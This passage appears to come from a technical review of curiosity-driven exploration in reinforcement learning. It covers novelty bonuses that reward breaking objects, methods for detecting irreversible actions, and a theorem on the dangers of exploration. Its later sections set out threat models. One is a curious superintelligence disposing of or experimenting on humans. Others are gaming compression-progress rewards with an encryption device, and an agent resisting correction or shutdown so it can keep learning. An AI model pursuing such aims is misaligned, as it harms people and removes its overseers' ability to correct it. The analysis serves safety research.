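How long the vase survives depends on the discount factor, $\gamma$. Let $V$ be the discounted total of the bonuses that the agent can collect once the vase is broken. Waiting one more step reduces the present value of those bonuses by $(1-\gamma)V$, so the agent should break the vase when a step in the intact room earns less than that. For an agent that starts in a new room and visits the ten positions in turn, the results are:

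| Discount factor | $V$ | Bonus below which it breaks the vase | Visits to each position before it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.8 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 43.9 | 0.44 | 5 |
| 0.999 | 163.5 | 0.16 | 37 |

An agent with a higher discount factor waits longer before breaking the vase, but with any discount factor below 1 it eventually does, because the bonus in the intact room keeps falling towards zero. A higher discount factor also makes the agent willing to go to more trouble to break the vase. After visiting the room 100 times, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would give up about 150 steps of bonuses to fetch a hammer, compared with about 20 for an agent with a discount factor of 0.9.

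The bonus also depends on the agent's features. A shrunken grey screen, like the one used for the first pseudo-counts, may look the same whether the vase is intact or broken, in which case breaking it earns no bonus. A density model might also give only a small bonus for a second broken vase, because it resembles the first. A prediction-error bonus would be larger at the moment of impact than for the broken room afterwards, since the agent can't predict where the pieces will land. If its features record the pieces, the agent could keep earning that bonus until no vases were left.

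With resets, the vase is restored after each episode, but the agent keeps its visit counts. After enough episodes, the room with a broken vase is as familiar as the intact one, and the incentive to break the vase fades. Without resets, the agent can break each vase only once, so the room with that vase broken is always new to it when it decides whether to break it. Training in a simulator could make broken vases familiar, but it could also teach the agent that smashing unfamiliar objects earns reward, and a real building will contain objects that the simulator did not.

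These calculations assume an ideal agent that plans perfectly and cannot go anywhere else. Whether trained agents behave the same way is an empirical question, and the closest evidence comes from agents rewarded for change itself.

### An agent paid for its impact

The method in Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, short for Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration, uses the same learned features $\phi$ as ICM. Its bonus is not a prediction error, however, but the distance between the features before and after an action:

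$$r^i_t = \frac{\big\|\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big\|}{\sqrt{N_{ep}(s_{t+1})}}$$

The agent therefore earns the bonus even when it predicted the change perfectly. $N_{ep}$ counts how often the agent has visited the new state during the current episode, so repeating a change within an episode earns less each time.

Raileanu and Rocktäschel tested RIDE mainly in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms, doors, keys and boxes. Each episode has a newly generated layout, which makes ordinary novelty bonuses less useful because almost every state looks new. In one set of mazes, RIDE's average bonus was 0.0490 for opening a door, 0.0181 for moving forward and 0.0071 for turning. For the same three actions, RND's average bonuses were between 0.0026 and 0.0032, and ICM's were between 0.0052 and 0.0056.

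This preference for doors was useful. RIDE solved the hardest tasks, where some of the other methods earned no reward after more than 100 million frames. When the agents received only their bonuses, RIDE reached all ten rooms of newly generated mazes, while the count-based agent got as far as the fourth room, RND the third and ICM the second. But the preference for interacting with objects varied between environments. In a maze with locked doors and hidden keys, RIDE gave a bonus of 0.0005 for opening a door and 0.0003 for actions that did not involve objects.

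The episodic count was essential. Without it, the trained agent went back and forth between two states whose features were far apart. It visited no more than ten different states per episode in the largest maze, compared with about 100 for the full method. An agent with only the episodic count solved none of the tasks.

RIDE restarts its count with each episode, so breaking a vase earns the agent as large a bonus in the thousandth episode as in the first, provided that the features stay the same. The incentive to break the vase therefore lasts longer than it would with an ordinary count bonus. Raileanu and Rocktäschel present this persistence as an advantage. In their largest maze, the RIDE bonus was still substantial after 100 million frames, by which time the other bonuses had long been very low.

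In *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025) compare RIDE to effectance, psychologists' term for the motivation people get from seeing that their actions have consequences, including unintended ones. They write that RIDE's reward wanes as a situation becomes familiar. That is true within an episode, but a reset restores both the vase and the reward.

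Raileanu and Rocktäschel recognised that their agent might be drawn to changes that nobody wants. They tested this in a grid with moving obstacles, where chasing the obstacles would have earned large bonuses. The agent learned to avoid them, but it also lost 1 point and the episode ended whenever it hit one. The test shows that a clear penalty can outweigh the bonus, but not what happens when the designer hasn't thought to penalise a harm, such as breaking a vase. Raileanu and Rocktäschel suggest future work on algorithms that can distinguish desirable from undesirable impact.

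### A taste for rare changes

In C-BET (Change-Based Exploration Transfer), Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, reward changes for being rare instead of large:

$$r^i = \frac{1}{N(s') + N(c)}$$

$N(s')$ counts visits to the new state, and $N(c)$ counts how often the agent has seen the change, measured as the difference between its panoramic views before and after the action. When both counts are 100, the agent receives a bonus of 0.005. When it breaks its first vase, both counts are 1 and the bonus is 0.5, a hundred times as large. In the earlier example, the plain count bonus was only ten times as large for a new state as for a familiar one.

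A demonstration by Parisi and colleagues suggests that a plain count bonus may not always reward changing the environment. They gathered random experience in a grid world with a key and a door, then compared the bonuses for each action. Counting states alone made walking into the corners more valuable than picking up the key, while C-BET gave picking up the key the highest value. The comparison covers only the immediate bonus, not the bonuses for new states the agent could reach with the key. Still, it shows that a count bonus can favor unvisited corners over untouched objects, at least until the agent has explored the corners.

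C-BET also keeps novelty from running out by erasing its counts at random, with a probability of at most $1-\gamma$ per step. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, this happens at most once every 100 steps on average. Erasing the counts doesn't undo the agent's changes to the world. With a plain count bonus, frequent erasure would protect the vase in the earlier example, because the intact room would keep becoming new again. But with C-BET, the agent soon sees plenty of ordinary movement after each erasure, and breaking something is again among the rarest changes available.

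Parisi and colleagues use an example to explain why the wiping of counts must be random, and it has an unintended bearing on safety. An agent starts at A and can go to B or D. From B it can move back and forth to C, but it can never leave D. If the counts restart with every episode, the agent always chooses B and never enters D. They regard this as a fault because they want the agent to visit every state. With random wiping, it sometimes enters D. In their experiments it then loses the rest of the episode, but without resets it would lose the chance to do anything else.

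C-BET aims to train an agent to seek rare changes in some environments and then use what it learned in others. Parisi and colleagues trained the agent without a task in three types of MiniGrid maze, then tested it in ten, seven of them new. It interacted with objects more than any other agent and reached the goals more often, even before it had received any task reward. In Habitat, a simulator with realistic rooms, a C-BET agent trained in one apartment visited more than twice as many states in new scenes as agents trained with other bonuses. RIDE did poorly when first trained without a task, so its success in the earlier tests depended partly on also having a task reward.

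While the agent learns a new task, C-BET keeps the old exploration policy fixed and adds its preferences to those of the task policy. At first, the old policy's preferences largely determine what the agent does. An agent placed in an unfamiliar building would therefore tend to cause rare changes before it had learned which ones do harm. Parisi and colleagues suggest gradually reducing the influence of exploration if it conflicts with the task. They acknowledge that the agent may have become curious about dangerous objects during practice, and that a self-driving car must not run over pedestrians out of curiosity. They tested C-BET only in simulators.

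RIDE and C-BET show that agents learn to cause changes when rewarded for it, and that a policy trained this way can keep causing changes in environments it has never seen. The changes in these experiments were useful, such as opening doors and picking up keys. Neither tested the claim about the vase, that an agent with an ordinary novelty bonus will damage an environment because it has nothing new left to see there.

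### Learning which way time runs

An agent that could recognise irreversible changes might keep its curiosity and lose its interest in vases. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, train a neural network to give each state a number, $h(s)$, that tends to rise as time passes. They collect experience from an agent acting at random and choose $h$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{T}[h]$$

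The first term is the average rise in $h$ per step. The second, $\mathcal{T}$, is a regulariser with weight $\lambda$, which stops the network from making the values of $h$ arbitrarily large. If the agent moves from one position to another as often as it moves back, the rises and falls in $h$ cancel out, so giving the two positions different values doesn't increase the first term. If vases break and never mend, states with broken vases always come later, and $h$ can rise at every breakage.

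Rahaman and colleagues tested this in a seven-by-seven grid where about half the cells held a vase that broke if the agent entered. The learned $h$ stayed level as the agent moved around, but $h$ jumped by roughly the same amount each time the agent broke a vase, so it in effect counted broken vases. In the puzzle game *Sokoban*, where the player can push boxes but not pull them, $h$ rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall.

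They propose subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward whenever $h$ rises:

$$\hat r_t = r_t - k\,\max\{h(s_t) - h(s_{t-1}),\,0\}$$

Here $k$ sets the size of the penalty. They note that $r_t$ may include an exploration bonus, though it did not in their experiment. The agent explored with epsilon-greedy, earned 1 point for each step towards a goal and lost 4 for each breakage that $h$ detected. It broke fewer vases than an agent without the penalty, but reached the goal less often. Some goals may have been unreachable without breaking something. But the agent lost 10 points if it ran out of time, so breaking two vases to reach a goal would usually have been better than not reaching it. This suggests that the penalty also made the task harder to learn.

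Setting the size of the penalty would be harder with a novelty bonus. In the exhausted room with ten positions, breaking the vase raises the agent's discounted bonuses from 9.5 to 43.9 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. A penalty of 4 would not stop the agent from breaking the vase; the penalty would have to be above 34. A penalty that large could discourage exploration in general if the network sometimes mistook harmless moves for irreversible ones. *Go-Explore* warns of a similar effect in a robot that searches for disaster survivors and loses reward for damage to itself. At first, exploring is much more likely to damage the robot than to find anyone, so the robot may learn to stay where it is.

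Rahaman and colleagues also suggest using the arrow of time as a form of curiosity, with the reward

$$\hat r_t = -\big(h(s_t) - h(s_{t-1})\big)$$

Rahaman and colleagues proposed a curiosity reward for reaching states that random behaviour rarely reaches, such as the top of a hill. Unusually for a curiosity reward, it penalises breaking a vase. In a simulated garden where tomato plants dry out unless the agent waters them, a version of the reward rose and fell with how much moisture the agent restored. They calculated the reward for random behaviour and did not train an agent to maximise it, so its use for encouraging exploration is still only a proposal.

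The method has several weaknesses, most of which the paper describes. If the training experience came from an expert at repairing pottery, $h$ might learn that broken vases come first and intact ones later. Training on random behaviour avoids this, but such behaviour does not reach every part of a complicated environment. This is a serious limitation for a curious agent, because its bonus leads it to the places that random behaviour misses. If the experience contains no path between two states, $h$ may give both the same value, which would make an irreversible step between them look harmless. A visible clock also misleads the network, because its reading rises whatever the agent does.

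### Estimating what an agent can undo

*There Is No Turning Back* (2021), by Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues, also learns from the order of events, by training a classifier to predict which of two observations from the same stretch of experience came first. If the classifier is always right, the agent probably can't get back from the later observation to the earlier one. If it does no better than chance, the agent has gone both ways, and the change is probably reversible.

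Grinsztajn and colleagues use this estimate in two ways. Reversibility-aware exploration (RAE) subtracts a penalty when a transition looks too hard to reverse, so the agent may still do something irreversible if the reward is high enough. Reversibility-aware control (RAC) rejects any action that looks too irreversible and makes the agent choose again. Despite RAE's name, neither method adds a novelty bonus.

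In a small environment called Turf, an agent can reach its goal along a stone path or across grass, which turns brown permanently when stepped on. An ordinary agent had no preference between the two, but with RAE it learned to keep to the path. With RAC, it learned more slowly but never spoiled any grass during training. On a set of 1,000 *Sokoban* levels, the agent performed better with RAE and consistently solved every level. Avoiding irreversible mistakes can therefore make exploration more productive, as Moldovan and Abbeel found with their Mars rover.

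The most striking result came from Cartpole, where the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart. Grinsztajn and colleagues extended the time limit from 200 steps to 50,000. Two standard learning agents balanced the pole for at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. Random actions filtered by RAC kept it up seemingly indefinitely, even though the filter had learned only from random attempts that lasted 20 steps on average. Cartpole suits the method because a pole that is hard to bring back upright is also about to fall.

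The classifier is less suited to tasks where an action can take many moves to undo. Pushing a *Sokoban* box against a wall is sometimes reversible, but in one example from *There Is No Turning Back*, restoring the original position takes at least 17 moves. *Learning to Undo* (2025) argues that the classifier misses such long routes back because it compares observations within a fixed window of time, and also criticises the use of one threshold for every situation. Its method keeps a running estimate of whether the agent can return within a chosen number of steps, and can roll back a mistaken move.

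Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, identify another problem with learning from the order of events. When an object has fallen off a table and come to rest out of reach, every later observation is the same. A classifier can't put identical observations in order, so it can't distinguish a permanent loss from a harmless pause unless it recognises the fall itself.

Shaik and Venkataraman's benchmark makes simulated tasks gradually less reversible without changing how hard the goal is to reach. In one task, a robot arm moves objects around a table to goals that are set progressively closer to the edge. Without resets, the share of test runs that ended with the object irretrievably lost rose from 0.10 to 0.95. With resets, it stayed at zero. When they added a shelf within the arm's reach to catch falling objects, the object left the table just as often, but the arm could always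 recover it. They also tested the rollback method from *Learning to Undo*, along with several methods designed for safety or for learning without resets, on a task with a trap that pulls harder than the robot can push. As the trap grew, agents using each of these methods got stuck more often. An agent that planned with a learned model was also caught while exploring, though it eventually learned to cross the trap at speed.

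They do not attribute these losses to a novelty bonus. The agents in Rahaman and colleagues' grid also broke vases without any curiosity bonus, because the vases were in the way, so broken objects alone would not confirm that novelty bonuses make agents destructive. An experiment would have to show that an agent breaks more with a bonus than without one, and that it does so mainly after it has run out of new things to find in the room. The vase grid could test this if the agent had to go out of its way to reach a vase.

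A reversibility estimate also needs examples of things going wrong. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to recognise when the agent is in an irreversible state so that a person can intervene, which helps only if the person can still fix the problem. The vase-counting network learned from 4,096 random walks through rooms full of vases. The Turf agent stayed off the grass throughout its training because a random agent had already produced the data by trampling it.

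## Curiosity proposed as the final goal of an advanced AI

An agent that collects novelty bonuses has a reason to leave a vase intact while it can still learn from the vase. Two public proposals go further and would make curiosity the final goal of an AI far more capable than people, pursued for its own sake rather than as a bonus added to a task. Jürgen Schmidhuber made the first proposal in 2009, and Elon Musk made the second in 2023.

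### Compression progress

Schmidhuber's proposal rewards an agent for finding shorter ways to record what it has observed. The reward, known as compression progress, is

$$r^i = C(p_t, h_{t+1}) - C(p_{t+1}, h_{t+1})$$

Here $h_{t+1}$ is the agent's whole history up to step $t+1$, $p_t$ is its compression program before the latest round of learning, and $p_{t+1}$ is the program afterwards. $C$ is the number of bits needed to store the history with a given program.

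Suppose the agent has 1,000 readings from a light that alternates between on and off. Before it notices the pattern, it needs 1,000 bits to store them. An instruction to repeat "on, off" 500 times might take only 50 bits, so the agent gets a reward of 950 bits for noticing the pattern. After that, the light gives no more reward. A thousand coin tosses give no reward at any point, because they almost never have a shorter description.

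Schmidhuber (2010) adds a separate component that chooses actions to maximize this reward in the future. The agent therefore looks for or creates situations where it can make progress, as well as finding patterns in whatever it encounters.

Schmidhuber presented the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who was in the audience, recalls him calling it the best and most moral goal an AI could have, since it would lead the AI to do science and make art. Science fits the formula well because one physical law can replace many separate observations.

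### The encryption objection

Yudkowsky replied in the question session that science is not the best way to earn this reward. The AI could earn more of it with a device that encrypts a regular stream of ones and zeros using a random key and then reveals the key.

Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a 256-bit key. The output looks like noise, so the agent has to store all million bits. Once the agent has the key, it can replace those bits with the key, the decryption method and the words "a million zeros", which earns it nearly a million bits of progress. The device then picks a new key and starts again. The agent can keep earning this reward even if it knows how the device works, because finding a key unaided could take up to $2^{256}$ attempts.

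This agent would ignore a television showing static. But Schmidhuber defines curiosity as a desire for data with regularities that are not yet known, and the encrypted zeros, which never run out, fit that definition exactly.

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) analyses a similar example from Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom number generator expands a random seed of $n$ bits into $2^n$ bits that look random. An agent that stores the $2^n$ bits and then looks up the seed can replace them with the seed and the generator's short program, and choosing a larger $n$ makes the gain arbitrarily large. The trick fails if the agent has unlimited computing time, because it can then store the start of the sequence, test every possible seed against it, and compress the rest without looking up the seed. But Looks points out that compression progress is intended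 for agents that lack the computing time for such a search.

Looks suggests weighting data by importance, so that the agent is rewarded for compressing books or pictures of faces but not for compressing a pseudorandom sequence. This would work against the device, but somebody would have to choose the weights, and much of the appeal of curiosity as a goal was that nobody would have to list what matters.

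Schmidhuber does not seem to have answered Yudkowsky in print. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, explain why noise should not count as interesting, but their main text does not discuss encryption. They argue that recent progress is the best sign of future progress. By that rule, the device would look promising as long as it kept revealing keys.

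Mittal and Gupta (2026) offer a more technical defence in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*. They score the agent's model on a fixed, sealed set of test data. If $L_t$ is the model's error on that set after step $t$, the reward for that step is $L_{t-1} - L_t$, and the rewards over $T$ steps add up to $L_0 - L_T$. The total depends only on how much the model has improved, and the device's keys do not help it predict the test data. The reward must be negative when the model gets worse, or the agent could gain reward by forgetting something and learning it again. The guarantee also fails when the score comes from the agent's own stream of experience, as in Schmidhuber's formula. So the repair again requires people to decide in advance what the AI should understand, and it places no limit on what the AI does to improve its score.

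### Agents that seek knowledge

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) gives a more formal account of curiosity as a goal. It describes an agent that needs no teacher and aims only to explore its world optimally. The agent starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives each a prior weight, and discards those that its observations contradict. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) defines the agent's utility as $u(h) = -\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total weight of the hypotheses that still fit the history $h$. The agent tries to minimize that weight by some distant future step.

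This works in a world without randomness, where every surprise rules something out. In a random world, the agent's uncertainty about its next observation has two parts:

$$H(o) = I(o;\nu) + \mathbb{E}\big[H(o \mid \nu)\big]$$

The left side is the entropy of the observation $o$, which measures how unpredictable $o$ is to the agent. The first term on the right, $I(o;\nu)$, is the information that $o$ carries about which environment $\nu$ the agent is in, and the second is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew $\nu$. For a coin that the agent knows to be fair, the equation is 1 = 0 + 1.

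*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that an entropy-seeking agent maximises the left side, so noise distracts it. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that the 2011 agent "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever". *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) presents a version that maximises only the information term. The paper shows that this agent does not treat noise as information and learns to predict even the results of actions it does not take.

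Ring and Orseau also considered an agent that can rewrite its own observations, using what they call a delusion box. An agent that maximises reward will set the box to show the maximum reward forever, and one that maximises correct predictions will set it to show something predictable. A knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from a message it wrote itself, and Orseau concludes that knowledge can't be faked the way reward can.

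The agents in these arguments have unlimited computing power, so they could work out the key before Yudkowsky's device revealed it. The device is therefore not a counterexample to Orseau's conclusion about them. Any real AI has limited computing power and might learn something from the device, so the conclusion may not hold for it.

A knowledge-seeking agent also has a reason to survive, because it learns nothing once it is destroyed. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. For the agent at the two doors, this would be an improvement on a count-based bonus if it already had reason to suspect the drop. But Ring and Orseau note that the agent must also prevent its environment from modifying it, so that it can keep choosing actions intelligently. That environment includes the people who built the agent. Ring and Orseau suggest that a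 knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence because it would not deceive itself, but such an agent could still be unsafe for others.

### Musk's "maximally curious" AI

Musk described his plan in July 2023, around the launch of his AI company xAI. Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes it at length. An AI that is trying to understand the universe will favour humanity, Musk argues, because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He prefers this to programming morality into an AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use. He also worries that an AI trained to be good could flip into the opposite. (Alexander doubts that this happens much, and points out that a curious AI could equally flip into one that loves boring moon rocks.)

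The plan has some merit, because a curious AI would have a reason not to kill off humanity. Doing so would be irreversible, and the AI would lose the chance to discover whatever it had not yet learned from people, including things it had not thought to look for. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe biological systems as an almost endless source of regularities, where each discovery uncovers new puzzles. If human societies are like that too, a patient AI might never run out of things to learn from them.

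But Musk compares a world with people to one without them, whereas a superintelligence could choose among everything it might make from the same matter and energy. Curiosity would protect humanity only if the AI could learn more from people than from any of those alternatives. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this very unlikely. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free humans are an inefficient way to produce truths. Alexander expects such an AI to scan everyone, dispose of the originals and run simulations. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's own examples of rich data include the Mandelbrot set and Conway's Game of Life (a simple grid program that produces complicated patterns), neither of which needs people.

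A defender could answer that a superintelligence would give up little by keeping the original, since Earth is a tiny part of what it could reach. That is a fair reason to think some humans might survive, but not that they would live well. Alexander writes that scientists are curious about fruit flies, and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and use the other half as a control group.

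A curious agent can also lose interest. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of contented rats, learned what happened, and went back to harsher experiments. Herrmann and Schmidhuber estimate how quickly the chance of further discoveries falls in an idealised setting. Under two of their three assumptions about what kinds of data exist, each extra bit of model complexity that brings no new discovery roughly halves the chance that any discoveries remain. After ten such bits, the chance is about one in a thousand, ignoring smaller terms in the formula. They expect structured natural data to keep yielding discoveries for longer, so the figure doesn't predict how long an AI would stay interested in humanity, but it shows how quickly an agent could have reason to move on.

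The AI also might not be curious about the parts of human life that people value. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that what produces learning progress for a human may not do so for a machine. Alexander gives the example of an AI that finds fingerprints the most complex thing about people and food culture the least interesting, so it grows a trillion fingers in vats and feeds everyone sludge.

Musk has kept the idea but modified it. In late 2025 he named truth, beauty and curiosity as the three most important things for AI, according to Newsio's *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI* (2025). In an interview broadcast in October 2026 and published in Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he again based alignment on truth and curiosity but doubted that humans could stay in control. He compared their future position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, whom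 people observe from a distance without trying to rule them. With this comparison he comes close to conceding Alexander's point, since the chimpanzees survive but cannot decide how large the reserve is.

Musk suggested a different goal in an interview released on December 1, 2026. According to 虎嗅网's December translation, he said an AI could aim to maximise humanity's total freedom of action. Unlike curiosity, that goal would rule out the vats and the control group. But it is a moral goal that somebody has chosen, so it lacks the advantage Musk claimed for curiosity in 2023.

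### How much depends on superintelligence

Experiments with agents trained on novelty bonuses support part of the case against both proposals. Some of these agents fixated on televisions, which is evidence for Alexander's guess that something boring can satisfy most formal definitions of curiosity too well. What counts as novel also depends on the features used, since a pseudo-count treats two places as the same whenever its density model does.

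The experiments offer much less support for the lethal scenarios. Researchers provided the televisions, and none of the agents built one. To construct an encryption device, scan a population or take a planet apart, an AI would need great power over the physical world, long-range plans, and a goal that it pursued to the extreme with nobody able to stop it. Yudkowsky, Soares and Musk all assume a superintelligence with such abilities. A weaker AI with the same goal might do unproductive research but cause no greater harm.

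Training might also fail to produce the goal. A novelty bonus is at least an exact formula, so researchers can calculate which behaviour maximises it, as Viteri and colleagues did for the machine with the alarm. Even so, an agent may not learn that behaviour, as Mahankali and colleagues found with RND in their grid world.

Alexander argues that if trainers instead reward an AI for actions that look curious, they cannot tell which of many related goals it has learned. It might explore jungles and send probes to Neptune because it wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could reach that goal most easily by emptying the solar system. Another AI might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because they would complicate what it has to know.

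Alexander would prefer an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be maximally curious and, if it began dissecting people, order it to stop. An AI whose final goal was curiosity would have no such reason to obey, and Ring and Orseau's argument implies that it would have a reason to resist correction. This danger requires weaker assumptions than the others. The AI would only have to understand that it will learn less if somebody changes its goal or switches it off, and would not need to be able to dismantle a planet.

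## The theorem that enough exploration destroys or disables the agent

Unlike an agent whose goal is knowledge, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent explores to find out whether something it has not tried would earn more reward. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter consider agents that are guaranteed to find this out eventually in any world. They prove that if the world contains permanent dangers, the exploration needed for that guarantee will destroy such an agent or leave it largely powerless.

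### Weak and strong asymptotic optimality

The proofs for R-max and MBIE-EB assume a finite number of states, so that the agent can visit each one many times. Cohen, Catt and Hutter instead allow any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. What happens next may depend on the whole history, and the environment never resets.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, scaled so that earning the maximum reward forever has a value of 1. The best value that any policy could achieve from the same point is $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between the two closes with probability 1:

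$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero. Suppose the agent has two slot machines, one paying out two-thirds of the time and the other one-third. A strongly optimal agent's probability of choosing the better machine on a given step has to approach 1 over time. A weakly optimal agent can keep returning to the worse machine in bursts, as long as the share of its time spent on them goes to zero.

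Both standards are lenient because, like Strehl and Littman's theorem, they compare the agent with the best policy from its current position, so an agent stuck in a pit can count as optimal. Even so, few exploration methods meet either one. Epsilon-greedy can fail when something important can be discovered only at ever longer intervals, because the agent may never happen to act randomly at the right moment. Thompson sampling meets the weak standard. In this method, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again.

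### Destruction, incapacitation and danger

Cohen, Catt and Hutter deliberately leave the definition of destruction open. Their theorem covers any event $E$, so readers can supply their own definition, such as every later reward being zero or the agent's actions no longer affecting anything it observes.

An event $E$ is accessible infinitely often if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which the agent could cause $E$. More exactly, some computable policy would cause $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$ if the agent followed it for $k$ steps from that situation, where $k$ and $\varepsilon > 0$ are fixed. If this stops being true, $E$ has become inaccessible.

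A dangerous environment is one where the agent's destruction is accessible infinitely often. The agent is incapacitated if its destruction has become inaccessible. This is a disability in the sense that an autopilot that could not crash the plane with any sequence of commands would no longer be flying it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter point out that psychiatric hospitals treat even a pen as giving a person the capacity for self-destruction. They make an exception for a program that only plays chess, which loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself.

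### The theorem and its proof

The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven: the agent's value never gets arbitrarily close to 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not at nearly every step of the future that counts toward its value. Without this assumption, an agent already earning the maximum could safely stop exploring, since nothing could be better.

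Under the No Heaven assumption, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event $E$, with probability 1, $E$ either happens or becomes inaccessible. For a weakly optimal agent, $E$ either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning opportunities for $E$ no longer make up a lasting share of the agent's time. A weakly optimal agent might therefore survive a danger that it encounters more and more rarely.

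An example shows why the strong version holds. An agent keeps coming to a rope bridge. It has crossed nine times and found nothing on the other side. Suppose it will never cross again. A second, imaginary environment is identical to the real one until the tenth crossing, after which it gives the maximum reward forever. A computer could simulate this environment if it could simulate the real one, so the agent's guarantee has to hold there too.

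If the agent never makes the tenth crossing, it sees the same things in both environments and behaves the same way in both. In the imaginary environment, crossing would be worth 1 each time the agent came to the bridge, but its own policy would be worth less than 1 by a margin that never disappears, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore cross a tenth time, and the same argument applies to every later crossing. Cohen, Catt and Hutter extend this from single actions to policies of any fixed length, and call the result the Try Everything Lemma.

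If each crossing has a chance of at least $\varepsilon$ of breaking the bridge and killing the agent, the agent's chance of surviving $n$ crossings is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, that bound is 37% for 100 crossings and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. The agent keeps crossing as long as it can, so it either dies in a crossing or loses access to the bridge.

The imaginary reward resembles the fictitious paradise in R-max, but R-max stops assuming its paradise exists after a set number of trials. An asymptotically optimal agent can never rule out the reward, because the reward might always be one trial away. As a child, one of the paper's three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not rule it out and might be missing a great deal.

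Because $E$ can be any event, the theorem also covers harm to people and the environment. If the agent keeps having the opportunity to poison a river or kill a bystander, it will eventually do so unless something removes the opportunity.

### What the theorem means for novelty bonuses

The theorem does not apply directly to agents with pseudo-counts or RND, because they have no guarantee of asymptotic optimality. Their bonuses usually fade, so an agent may stop crossing the bridge after 20 crossings and survive, but it will have explored too little to be sure that it has missed nothing.

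This doesn't make the agent safe. If the bonus takes 100 crossings to fade, the agent has a 63% chance of dying before then. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long an agent will last, so a practical agent with no guarantee of optimality could die much sooner than an optimal one.

The last step of the proof does apply to some of these agents, because it requires only that an agent repeatedly try something with a fixed minimum risk. An agent could do this even if it isn't guaranteed to be optimal, because its bonus never quite disappears, as with PixelCNN, or is renewed when its counts are erased, as in C-BET.

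The theorem implies that no bonus can guarantee both that an agent will eventually find the best policy in every computable environment and that it will stay safe in a dangerous one. Cohen, Catt and Hutter therefore criticise the habit of assuming ergodicity, which means assuming that no mistake is permanent. They argue that an algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often works almost as well on another, but one designed for a world without permanent mistakes may fail catastrophically in a world that has them.

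They contrast these agents with AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI may stop exploring for good. In a simplified example, one button always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the second button will never give a reward. At the start, trying the second button once and sticking with whatever works has an expected value of 0.5875, so exploring is worthwhile. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt then has an expected value of at most 0.455, less than the certain 0.5, so the agent never tries again. It may lose half its possible reward forever, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider this reasonable given the harm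 exploration can do.

### Objections on the forum

Cohen presented the paper in an online forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, and summarised his view as "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He recommended having a person or another trusted party explore instead.

One commenter asked why the paper doesn't recommend Bayesian agents like AIXI. Cohen replied that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior, the beliefs it starts with, and that almost any policy is optimal for some prior. A Bayesian agent may balance learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but nothing ensures that the balance is right. If people are available to guide the agent towards situations where learning and safety conflict less, he sees no reason not to use them.

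Another commenter objected that the theorem is about agents prepared for any possible universe, including one where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The commenter argued that people know this won't happen, so they can do well without trying everything. Cohen answered that people are only fairly sure of this, and that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty, agents still have to choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. His example was slowing down some areas of science in case they lead to a disastrous discovery.

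The objection is partly right. The proof relies on imaginary environments that suddenly give a reward after some arbitrary number of attempts, and an agent that could rule these out would not have to keep crossing the bridge. But if the agent can't safely learn to rule them out from its own experience, somebody has to supply that knowledge.

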